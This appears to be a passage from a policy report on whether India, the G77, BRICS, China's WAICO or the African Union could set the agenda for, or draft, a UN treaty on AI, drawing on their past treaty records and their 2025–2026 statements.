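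Jaishankar argues that countries do not have to pick a side. "The world will not be defined by binary choices," he wrote in September, according to Prokerala's *Global South's voice will continue to matter amidst geopolitical fragmentation, conflicts* (2026). That is a sensible foreign policy for India but a mixed qualification for drafting an AI treaty. Pax Silica probably makes India more useful for persuading Washington to accept a modest text and less credible as a drafter of strong articles on access. Since developing countries most want a champion on access, Pax Silica seems to hurt India more than it helps.

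### What India can bring to the table

A drafting state needs experts who understand what it is regulating, but it doesn't need a frontier model. It also helps to have something to offer. India has more experts and more to offer than most developing countries.

The government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of a little over $1 billion. By October 2026 it had assembled more than 38,000 high-end GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and was adding 20,000 more, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). The communications minister said users pay about a third of the global average price. The IndiaAI Mission is a large public programme but small beside private ones. The American company xAI, for example, had about 200,000 such chips at a single site in 2025.

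Other countries may be more interested in how India provides the chips than in how many it provides. Private firms own and run the hardware, and the government decides who may use it and at what price. According to *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), start-ups, researchers and universities get subsidies of up to 40 per cent, and start-ups building general-purpose models can get the full cost in return for giving the state an equity stake of roughly 2 to 4 per cent. A treaty article on access could copy this arrangement, with an international fund paying the subsidies instead of the Indian treasury. Sharma and Munga warn that poorer countries lack India's budget, talent and bargaining power with suppliers, and they suggest that African countries pool their purchases.

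India depends on other countries for AI hardware. During the February summit, G42, a state-owned Emirati company, agreed to build one of India's most powerful AI supercomputers. According to Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, the machine uses Emirati capital and American chips, but Indian rules will govern it and the data must stay in the country. Joshi concludes that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most states and that India's best option is to spread its dependence among several partners. This dependence also limits how hard India can bargain. In a dispute over an access article, the United States could slow chip deliveries, and India has nothing comparable to withhold.

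India's own models are improving from a low base. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026, and BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium, released one with 17 billion. Parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, are a rough guide to its size. The largest Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already had about a trillion. The Indian models are good at Indian languages, their main purpose, but they give India little first-hand experience of the dangers that a treaty's frontier-risk provisions would address.

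India's AI Safety Institute does not fill this gap yet. Vaishnaw announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and public bodies, each working on its own subject, without a large central laboratory like Britain's. Early projects under the government's programme covered subjects such as bias, deepfake detection and privacy. Kenya, but not India, was among the ten governments that founded an international network of safety institutes in November 2024. An Indian delegation could draft an article on incident reporting, because the country's telecommunications engineers have written a national standard for it. It would have to borrow expertise from Britain, the United States or the companies that build frontier models to draft an article on testing those models.

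India's workforce is probably its best asset. The communications minister said Indians contribute about 5 per cent of the more popular open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that India ranks first in the world for relative AI skill penetration. Few other developing countries could send engineers to every parallel session of a negotiation for three years.

### The solar treaty: India as founder

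India has drafted and launched a treaty before. Modi and the French president, François Hollande, announced the International Solar Alliance at the Paris climate conference in November 2015. The treaty opened for signature a year later and entered into force in December 2017, after fifteen states ratified it. Two years from announcement to binding law is fast for a treaty. More than a hundred countries eventually joined, and the headquarters are near New Delhi, on land the Indian government provided.

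The speed came from asking members for very little. Members join the Alliance's programmes voluntarily, and its budget relies on voluntary contributions. No party has to install a solar panel, pay a fixed sum or share a patent. The treaty created a secretariat and an assembly to combine demand from many small countries so that they could buy equipment and borrow money more cheaply.

A similar treaty for AI could let members place joint orders for computing power, train officials together and share data sets in neglected languages, through an organisation with a legal personality and a budget. This would give them more than the AI summit declaration did, and India could probably have it running within three years. It would not oblige anyone who owns frontier AI to share it. The International Solar Alliance aimed to mobilise $1 trillion for solar power by 2030, but it cannot make anyone provide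 the money. The United States joined in 2021, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal.

### The Covid waiver: India as claimant

In October 2020 India and South Africa made a far more demanding proposal, asking World Trade Organization (WTO) members to suspend most intellectual property rights over products for preventing, containing or treating Covid-19. The suspension would have covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for tests and medicines as well as vaccines. Any country with a capable factory could then have made these products without permission from the companies that developed them.

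More than sixty governments co-sponsored the two countries' proposal, and about a hundred supported it. In May 2021 the United States, normally the strictest defender of patents, said it would back a waiver for vaccines. But the WTO works by consensus, and the European Union, Britain and Switzerland, which are home to large drug companies, remained opposed. The text that broke the deadlock came out of talks among only four parties: India, South Africa, the United States and the European Union.

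WTO members adopted a decision in June 2022, twenty months after the request and well after the worst of the pandemic. It covered only vaccine patents. Governments could already override a patent in an emergency by issuing a compulsory licence, and the decision mainly let them export more of the vaccines made under such a licence. Members promised to decide within six months whether to include tests and treatments, but failed to agree. No government is known to have used the decision.

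This case is the most useful of the three for AI, because India was asking the owners of a technology to give some of it up. It shows that India can draft a text, build a coalition of a hundred countries and even change the US position, but that this was not enough under consensus, where a few determined states could hold out. The final text dropped trade secrets, although vaccine makers needed know-how as much as permission. The trained parameters, data and methods that make a frontier model valuable are also mostly secret, so an access article that covered only patents would transfer almost nothing.

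### The nuclear treaties: India as refuser

India has also refused two of the most important arms control treaties of the past century, and gave the same reason both times. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967, and requires every other party to forgo nuclear weapons. India took part in the talks but declined to sign. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in the journal *Foreign Affairs*.

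India's refusal of the test-ban treaty is stranger, because the idea was partly its own. India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, and the country co-sponsored the 1993 resolution supporting negotiations on a ban. By 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, was objecting that the text set no date for disarmament and let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons without test explosions. India then blocked the treaty, and two years later it tested five nuclear devices.

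India lived with restrictions on nuclear trade for more than thirty years, but in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their rules. It could then buy reactors and uranium without having signed either treaty. Indian diplomats can reasonably conclude that a large country can wait out a treaty it considers unfair.

India does accept some binding limits. In 1996 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the same weapons for everyone. It declared a stockpile that it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009. India objects to rules that let the countries already ahead keep what others may not acquire.

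A limit on frontier AI could fall on either side of that line. If a treaty let American and Chinese companies keep their best models but barred newcomers from building equivalents, Indian diplomats would immediately see it as another Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would open by quoting Jaishankar's sentence about each nation's right to its own models. India would much more readily accept a rule that required the same tests of any model above a given level of capability. Such a rule would affect hardly any Indian companies for several years.

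India can also take a full part in drafting a treaty without joining it. It spent five years negotiating the UN convention against cybercrime, and the BRICS leaders endorsed that convention at their New Delhi summit in September 2026. By then 82 countries had signed and three had ratified, but India had done neither, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026). Other governments would want some assurance that India intended to join an AI treaty before they let it lead the drafting.

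### The argument over Indian leadership

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues at Carnegie India make the most confident case for India, based on the February summit. Sharma and Munga make the more practical case that India has already built shared computing and digital public services that other developing countries could adapt. Even Görgen, who criticizes India for not using its position, accepts that it had the legitimacy to speak for a significant part of the Global South and enough political capital to propose a new kind of governance.

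India's record of bringing governments together extends beyond AI. As host of the G20 in 2023, it got members to agree on a joint declaration despite bitter disagreement over the war in Ukraine, and it secured a permanent seat for the African Union. Few other governments could have done either. Its role in securing that seat would help India if it sought African votes for a negotiating mandate.

Indian help to Africa has a more uneven history. In the 2000s and 2010s, the Pan-African e-Network linked African universities and hospitals to Indian ones for teaching and medical consultations. Sharma and Munga judge the results moderate because a top-down structure caused delays and left responsibilities unclear. They expect such problems to matter even more with AI. African governments considering an Indian draft on capacity-building would have reason to ask for a share in running whatever it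 created.

In *New Powers* (2010), Amrita Narlikar, a political scientist who studies negotiation, found that India had kept its habit of saying no in international negotiations even as its power grew. A state that negotiates this way can be an excellent leader of a blocking coalition, but a state drafting a treaty has to concede parts of its own position to keep other states' support. The G20 declaration suggests that India can do this when it is the host and its prestige depends on the result. The solar treaty suggests the same, though no state had much to concede in that negotiation.

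Wariness among India's neighbours is a more immediate problem. Pakistan did not endorse the AI summit declaration and has long campaigned against a permanent Indian seat on the Security Council. Since 2009 it has used the consensus rule in Geneva to block talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear bomb material, largely because it worries about India's stocks. It could also block AI treaty talks under an Indian chair if their mandate required consensus. Smaller neighbours have grievances too. Mohamed Muizzu won the presidency of the Maldives in 2023 after promising to send Indian soldiers home. South Asia's regional organisation has not held a summit since 2014, so India cannot count on its region's support in New York.

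Sharing the lead would ease several of these difficulties. India worked with South Africa on the Covid waiver and with France on the solar treaty, and it has never launched a major treaty alone. Jaishankar met the South African and Brazilian foreign ministers in New York in September 2026, continuing two decades of regular meetings among the three countries. To write a joint draft with them, India would first have to address Brazil's reported objection that the AI summit declaration ignored the UN. Pakistan would find it harder to dismiss a text from three continents as an Indian project.

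## Could the G77 or BRICS set the agenda, and does China lead them already?

The G77 has enough votes to open treaty talks on AI at the United Nations, and BRICS includes several governments that other developing countries tend to follow. Neither group seems to have asked for such talks. Both want capacity, technology and a larger say, mostly on voluntary terms. China has provided a good deal of their language on AI, and in July 2026 it founded its own organisation, WAICO, which 38 states have signed up to. China therefore already leads on the agenda, but it has not produced a draft treaty for the whole UN.

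### How the G77 reaches a position

The G77 works by consensus. The chair's diplomats circulate a draft statement, and the other members propose amendments. Once nobody objects, the chair reads out the agreed statement on the group's behalf. In long negotiations, the chair usually asks a diplomat who knows the subject, often from another member state, to coordinate the group's position. The chair rotates each January among Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, so an African state should succeed Uruguay in 2027.

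China takes part in the G77 but does not regard itself as a member, which is why the group speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". China contributes money and joins the consultations, so the group is unlikely to adopt a position on AI that China opposes.

This procedure suits broad principles. Members can easily agree on a sentence deploring the digital divide, but a sentence on who should pay for computing power would divide richer members such as Singapore from poorer ones such as Chad, and the easiest solution is to leave it out. The group is also slow in line-by-line talks, because its spokesperson has to consult the members before responding to a new proposal.

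The G77's numbers count for more in the General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the UN's scientific panel on AI despite strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A united G77 could pass a negotiating mandate the same way. The panel could start work without American help, but a treaty on chips or frontier models would achieve little without it. The G77 cannot make its members vote together, and a government hoping for American chips has a good reason to miss a vote on the mandate.

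### What the G77 asked for in 2026

On 13 January 2026, at the first consultations on the Global Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) said talks on AI governance must come with "adequate financing", capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". The last phrase is useful to a treaty drafter because it identifies who must act. The group also wanted the Dialogue to keep a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that the priorities of states would determine its results.

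At the Dialogue itself in July, Uruguay delivered a longer statement for the Group of 77 (2026). It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and made four requests:

- Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation and go beyond isolated training courses, to strengthen universities, research centres and regulators. Technology transfer and fair access to data and infrastructure should remain part of this work.
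- Governments should put "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building into operation.
- The Dialogue should connect discussion with implementation, by helping countries form partnerships and find expertise within the UN.
- The scientific panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN system should reinforce one another.

The group did not ask for a treaty in either statement. In July it told delegates that "we have built the architecture" and that the next challenge was implementation. A government that took this literally would see little need to spend three years negotiating a new treaty.

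The G77 did not ask for binding finance either. It asked for "voluntary" funding, a term from the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which all UN members asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity-building. The G77 is therefore asking rich countries to do something they have already accepted. This is a sensible way to get some money soon, but it will make it harder to demand compulsory contributions later. The July statement also no longer specified that technology should move from developed to developing countries.

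The group supported human oversight, transparency and safety for frontier AI in general terms, and said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". It did not mention capability limits, testing of frontier models or incident reporting. The scientific panel had just warned of catastrophic harm, but the group cited the panel's report only on the concentration of AI resources and the resulting inequality. It also insisted on "policy space", the freedom of each government to choose its own policies, which suggests that many members would be wary of limits.

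None of this proves that the G77 would oppose a treaty, and its first request might even lead to one, because permanent capacity-building needs an institution and a budget, and states often create both by treaty. The third request is more urgent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue's mandate allows for only one more session. If the G77 wants the Dialogue to become the UN's main platform on AI, it will have to secure a longer mandate in 2027, and could try to add treaty preparation at the same time.

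The group's priorities are popular with governments. The consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, as Tanner and colleagues report. Most other kinds ranked safety first. This suggests that the G77 has already set much of the agenda, at least among the delegations that would negotiate a treaty, but it has not yet specified what anyone should be obliged to do.

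### China's resolution of 2024

China proposed the General Assembly resolution most closely tied to these demands. Resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, passed on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It covers only non-military AI and encourages cooperation on training, infrastructure and technology. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which China can cite against American restrictions on chip exports.

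China followed up quickly. In September 2024 it announced an action plan on capacity-building "for good and for all", and in December it launched a group of friendly states at the UN to promote capacity-building, with Zambia as co-chair. A year later the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan, welcomed the UN's capacity-building resolution in a declaration on AI (*Declaration of the Council of Heads of State*, GMT8 Press, 2025). The G77 treated the Assembly's 2024 resolutions as foundations in its July statement.

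Developing countries were already demanding technology transfer at the UN in the 1970s, when China was poor and had little technology to offer, so China did not invent the G77's position. It has since applied that demand to AI and put it into a text that the whole Assembly accepted, which none of the larger developing countries had done before.

China can also support the demand while giving up little. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China. A duty to sell advanced chips to everyone would therefore fall mainly on American companies and their allies, and China would be among the buyers.

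### BRICS under Brazil and India

BRICS has no charter or permanent secretariat. The country that chairs it hosts the annual summit and drafts the leaders' declaration, which every member must accept. Its members have only ten votes in the General Assembly, so BRICS could influence a treaty mainly by agreeing on a common position early and taking it into the G77.

BRICS's fullest text on AI is the statement its leaders adopted in July 2025, when Brazil held the chair. It sets guidelines for non-military AI and gives the UN the central role in governance. Several passages would help someone drafting articles on access. The leaders wrote that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", and they wanted cooperation on access to AI technology and "critical components", which would include chips. D'Auria's summary for Brazil's official BRICS site centres on fair access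 and this right. Jaishankar's claim at the General Assembly in 2026 that each nation has a right to its own models is close to what India had already endorsed in this statement.

The statement is more original on intellectual property. BRICS leaders wanted protection against the unauthorised use of copyrighted work by AI, with room for "fair remuneration mechanisms". A Brazilian newspaper or an Indian film studio could then expect payment when a foreign company trained a model on its work. This is a narrow form of benefit-sharing, since the money would go to rights holders and not to governments or the public. But it is more concrete than anything in the two G77 statements.

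BRICS leaders also called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, with ethical development and responsible deployment. They said they worried that a few actors would control AGI and that other countries would become dependent on them. They left the handling of long-term risks to "national policies and security considerations". They did not mention losing control of AGI, propose limits on building it, or ask for a treaty or compulsory funding.

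Modi called the statement "a positive step" and asked for global standards to verify whether digital content is authentic, according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. In September 2025, before its term as BRICS chair began, India chaired a meeting in New York at which BRICS foreign ministers called for AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). Five months later, the declaration from India's own AI summit left out the UN. India seems willing to include the UN in a text for BRICS partners but omit it from one that needs an American signature.

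The BRICS foreign ministers met again in New Delhi in May 2026. They said AI could create major opportunities for growth and sustainable development, and wanted cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The meeting produced a chair's statement, which Backer (2026) reposted in full. Hosts often choose this form when members cannot agree on every paragraph of a joint text. The disagreement was probably about wars rather than AI, but it would damage a common position in treaty talks just as much.

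By September the leaders were able to adopt a joint declaration, which recognised AI's "immense opportunities" to stimulate growth and sustainable development for all (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The language is almost the same as in May, which suggests that India used its year in the chair to continue the group's existing position on AI.

Some of the wording in these Indian-chaired texts is recognisably Chinese. The BRICS declaration, as published in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026), commits members to reforming global governance in the spirit of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy that China also used to describe WAICO. In their September 2025 statement, the foreign ministers hoped that AI would serve "for good and for all", the slogan of China's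 2024 capacity-building plan. This suggests that China's vocabulary has become the group's default. It does not mean that India takes instructions from China, since diplomats often copy phrases and the first of these had appeared in earlier BRICS declarations.

China takes the BRICS chair in 2027, with the declared support of the other leaders. It will therefore draft the group's texts in the year that the second Global Dialogue meets and the UN reviews the Global Digital Compact. China could try to get BRICS to endorse WAICO or to propose a treaty mandate that China favors. India could block either under the consensus rule.

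### WAICO, from speech to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference on 26 July 2025. The same day, the conference released a Chinese plan for global AI governance that called AI an international public good, according to Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Less than three weeks earlier, China had joined the other BRICS leaders in warning that duplication in AI governance "must be avoided at all costs". China would presumably answer that no existing body did what WAICO was meant to do.

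President Xi Jinping promoted the idea later in 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. By June 2026 the Chinese government was speeding up its preparations, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The deputy prime ministers of Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan signed for their countries, as did a senior Indonesian minister and an official from the Russian president's office. Guterres attended. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the founders besides China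 as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian ones. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the next day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of those represented had not signed the agreement.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more governments that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's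 *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He also said the organisation was still being set up, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

The foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it is outside the UN, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives. It describes WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

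These tasks fall to the organisation, and the official accounts mention no duty on members to supply chips, publish models, contribute fixed sums or limit what their companies build. A founding agreement of this kind normally obliges members to take part in the governing bodies, give the organisation legal status and perhaps share its running costs. WAICO's probably doesn't go much further, since governments signed it within a year of the first speech. India's solar alliance also went from announcement to signature in about a year, and it required very little of its members.

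The standards work may matter more than the legal duties. Suppose WAICO members agree on a common way to test models or document training data, and dozens of ministries start to require it when they buy AI. A later UN treaty might require states to follow "relevant international standards", as trade agreements often do. The WAICO standard would be a strong candidate, and negotiators who had never attended a WAICO meeting would be debating a standard its members already used.

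### Why India stayed out

The Indian government does not seem to have given a public reason for staying out. An Indian opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as reasons, and warns that India could isolate itself. Both explanations are plausible, since Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, and India joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance five months before the signing in Shanghai.

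WAICO's Chinese headquarters cannot fully explain why India did not join, because India helped found two banks based in China. It is the second-largest shareholder, after China, in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing. In the BRICS bank in Shanghai, the founding members hold equal shares, and the first president was Indian. India had real power in both banks from the start. In WAICO it would have been one of about thirty signatories, including Pakistan, to a project that China proposed, hosted and named. Joining would also have meant endorsing a rival to India's own AI summit five months after holding it.

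India's behaviour at the World Trade Organization suggests another possible reason. India has resisted "joint statement initiatives", in which some members negotiate rules on subjects such as e-commerce without waiting for the rest. *India's WTO Paradox* (Mehta, 2026) argues that this resistance clashes with India's reforms at home. A government that dislikes some members making rules without the others might well object to WAICO. But India has been joining American-led groups all year, so it does not apply the principle consistently.

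### Has WAICO taken the place India wanted?

There is a good case that China already leads them. The voluntary Charter on access to AI from India's summit had 25 supporters in April 2026. WAICO, which works on the same subjects, has 38 signatories, a treaty and a headquarters. Brazil and Indonesia, both natural partners for an Indian initiative, signed on the first day. Brazil's choice is striking because its president had reportedly been reluctant to endorse India's declaration on the grounds that it ignored the UN. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for public management, to the Shanghai ceremony, as a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows.

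At the July conference, China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. India had opened a larger collection of the same kind, the Global AI Impact Commons, in February. But China can also offer computing power, cheap hardware and some of the best open-weight models in the world, a difference that a ministry choosing a partner would notice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had introduced an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 25 times the size of Sarvam's largest model.

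At least a hundred G77 members had not signed up to WAICO by November, which suggests that China does not yet lead the group. The 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members, and at least seven of them, including Russia, Belarus and Serbia, do not belong to the G77. The United States would be very unlikely to negotiate on a text that WAICO produced, and a treaty with frontier-risk provisions needs the United States. That leaves room for a drafter or chair that both China and the United States would accept, preferably a state tied to neither.

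India is a weaker candidate for that role than it was a year ago. After Pax Silica, it joined the United States and 24 other countries in an initiative on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks (webindia123, *India joins US and 24 nations in global 6G alliance*, 2026). In October it signed a ministerial statement with the United States and 13 other economies against excess industrial capacity and "non-market policies", a phrase American officials generally use for China (webindia123, *India joins US, 13 economies in joint statement*, 2026). India still belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and maintains broad diplomatic ties, but Chinese diplomats could easily argue that it has chosen a side on technology.

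Some governments have tried to join both camps. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Both powers would find it easier to accept than India, but it does not belong to the G77 and has far less diplomatic weight. Co-chairs from different camps might work better. El Salvador, which joined Pax Silica in June, co-chaired the UN Dialogue two weeks later without obvious difficulty.

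With WAICO, China seems to have taken one of the two roles that were open to India, that of founding a voluntary organisation for joint purchasing, training and shared tools. India's record with the solar alliance made it well suited to that role. If India now founded a similar organisation, it would have to persuade governments to attend a second set of meetings on the same topics. The other role, drafting a text that all UN members could negotiate, is still open. WAICO cannot easily fill it while the United States and most of the G77 remain outside.

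### What divides the members

Any state that takes that role will have to reconcile very different interests. China is the only frontier AI power in either group. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the science academies of the BRICS countries complained that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms", and China is one of those countries. China gains when other governments adopt its models and when the United States sells chips more freely. It would gain much less from a treaty article that required frontier developers to share revenue or hand over training methods, since Chinese companies would have to comply too.

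India, Brazil and Indonesia have large markets and want to build their own AI industries, so they want chips, data and the freedom to build. They may like benefit-sharing today, while they are mostly recipients, but that could change if a company such as Sarvam becomes an exporter during the life of a treaty. A limit on model size or capability would worry them more than it would worry countries that don't plan to build AI industries.

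The rich members, such as the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Singapore, can pay for computing power if the United States lets them buy it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed chip restrictions on the Emirates after the country supported it in the conflict with Iran, a fellow BRICS member. A government that can get chips through its own diplomacy has less reason to fight for a general right to them. It also has reason to fear a compulsory fund, because developed countries have pressed China and the Gulf states to contribute as donors in climate negotiations and would surely try the same with AI.

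Most G77 members have no plans to train a frontier model and cannot afford much computing power. They need money, trained officials and AI tools that work in local languages. They would gain the most from compulsory finance and lose the least from limits on frontier AI, provided that useful models remained available. They might therefore support frontier-risk provisions in exchange for funding, even if India and China were reluctant. The G77 has split along similar lines in climate talks, where small island states have demanded deep emissions cuts for three decades while oil exporters in the group resisted them.

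Alliances with the two powers also divide countries that share these economic interests. At least nine G77 members, from Argentina to the Emirates, have joined Pax Silica, while up to thirty have signed the WAICO agreement. Either set of countries could block a strong G77 position on chip exports, so the group will probably keep calling for "access" without specifying to what. A small island state that wants more would do better to propose a text with partners who share its interests and bring it to the G77 later.

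## What could the African Union bring?

African states make up about two-fifths of the G77 and, unlike the G77 as a whole, have a permanent organisation, the African Union (AU), to prepare their joint positions. The AU is an observer in the UN General Assembly and cannot vote there, but it can broker a common position that the 54 African states in the UN then support with their votes. That makes it well suited to winning a negotiating mandate for an AI treaty. Writing the treaty would be harder, because the AU has few AI specialists and relies on foreign donors for much of its funding.

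Neither the AU nor the African Group seems to have called for a binding global treaty on AI in 2026. But the AU is preparing a common position on AI, and some of its recent demands go further than the G77's.

### How 54 states come to speak together

One of the aims in the AU's founding treaty is to promote and defend African common positions. The AU Commission, the organisation's civil service in Addis Ababa, usually drafts these positions. Experts and ministers from member states revise them, and heads of state approve the most important ones at their summit each February. A common position on debt was going through this process in late 2025. Finance ministers met in Johannesburg, and the AU Commission then called a ministerial consultation on the draft.

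The finished position is a political commitment, so a government that breaks ranks risks annoying its neighbours but faces no legal penalty.

If all 193 UN members voted, the African Group would need 43 votes from other states to open treaty talks by simple majority, and 11 to block a text that required a two-thirds majority. It has used its votes this way before, most notably to open talks on a UN tax convention.

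In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) suggests that the AU could gain influence by coordinating early, while others control the infrastructure and the agenda. The closest precedent for AI is the common position on international law in cyberspace that the AU adopted in January 2024. Mohamed Helal, an Egyptian law professor, led the drafting. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the AU's position goes beyond the European Union's by raising concerns specific to African states and other developing countries. Africa can therefore produce a serious legal text on technology with a small team, although that text interpreted existing law and included no requests for money or chips.

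### The continental strategy

The AU's main text on AI is its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which ministers from the member states approved in Accra that July. It covers 2025 to 2030 and sets out fifteen areas of action, including farming, health, data sets, skills and technical standards. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lay the foundation for a binding regional instrument. They note that it sorts risks differently from the European Union's AI law, with separate categories for environmental damage and for threats to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge.

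The strategy proposes workshops to agree common positions before major international meetings. It also recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI, including on "future planetary and existential risks". That reference is surprising in a document mostly about development, and neither the AI summit declaration nor the G77's statements in 2026 mentioned existential danger. An African negotiator who wanted to support frontier-risk provisions could cite the strategy, which the AU has already approved.

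The AU strategy's timetable is less helpful. It sets aside 2025 and 2026 for preparation, schedules a review for 2027 and leaves the core projects until 2028. The UN's second Global Dialogue and its review of the Global Digital Compact both fall in 2027, when the AU will still be deciding what to change in its strategy.

### The Kigali declaration and the $60 billion fund

African governments made larger promises at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text of their declaration and lists its signatories as 52 African states, the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development. The only African UN members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania. The declaration has far more African support than India or China has won for any AI text of its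 own.

The signatories promised regional data centres, affordable computing power for universities and start-ups, and a framework for African open data sets and open AI models. They also adopted an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The document uses stronger verbs than the AI summit declaration, with "we shall" throughout, but it is still a declaration and provides no way to check whether the signatories keep their promises.

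The best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money. Its aims include lifting 11 million people out of poverty and creating 500,000 jobs a year by 2030, according to allAfrica. The declaration says the fund "will be established" but does not name a contributor, a manager or a date.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much the Kigali fund has raised. In April 2026, a year after Kigali, the AU's Peace and Security Council was still asking the Commission to speed up the creation of an African fund for AI. Either the Kigali fund did not yet exist, or the Council meant a second fund that African governments would also have to fill. The Kigali fund's target is roughly a hundred times the AU's entire budget for 2024.

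An African delegation could cite the unfilled fund to argue for treaty finance, since nearly every African government has endorsed its target and list of uses. Donors would then ask how much those governments had paid in themselves.

### What the AU asked for in 2026

The most important AU statement of 2026 is the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) of 16 April. The council's fifteen member states, meeting at ministerial level, asked the Commission to speed up a common African position on AI and its effects on peace, security, democracy and development. They wanted fair benefit-sharing, and industrial policies that support technology transfer, data storage inside Africa and source code disclosure. They also stressed the need for coordinated African positions in global rule-making, but did not propose a global treaty.

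The demand for source code is unusually specific, and companies would fight it hard. Source code is also less useful than it seems, because a modern AI model's code is fairly short and most of the model's value lies in its trained parameters and the data behind them. A treaty article that covered only source code could leave African states with a program that does nothing useful.

The AU Peace and Security Council favoured "regulatory frameworks/charter" on AI, in line with the laws of war and meaningful human control, so a binding African instrument may come before an African proposal for a global one. At the same meeting, an Algerian minister called for an integrated continental framework, according to Algeria Press Service's *AU Peace, Security Council* (2026). The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* recommends that the AU take part in UN discussions on lethal autonomous weapons,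 which would give its officials some experience in the closest equivalent to AI treaty talks.

The clearest African request for a treaty came from outside government. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre with roots in South Africa, asked for red lines on AI in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue*, ideally as part of a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights. It also asked for a global fund for computing power in developing countries. The centre's founder, Rachel Adams, contributed to the AU strategy, so the idea could influence officials, but no African government has to adopt it.

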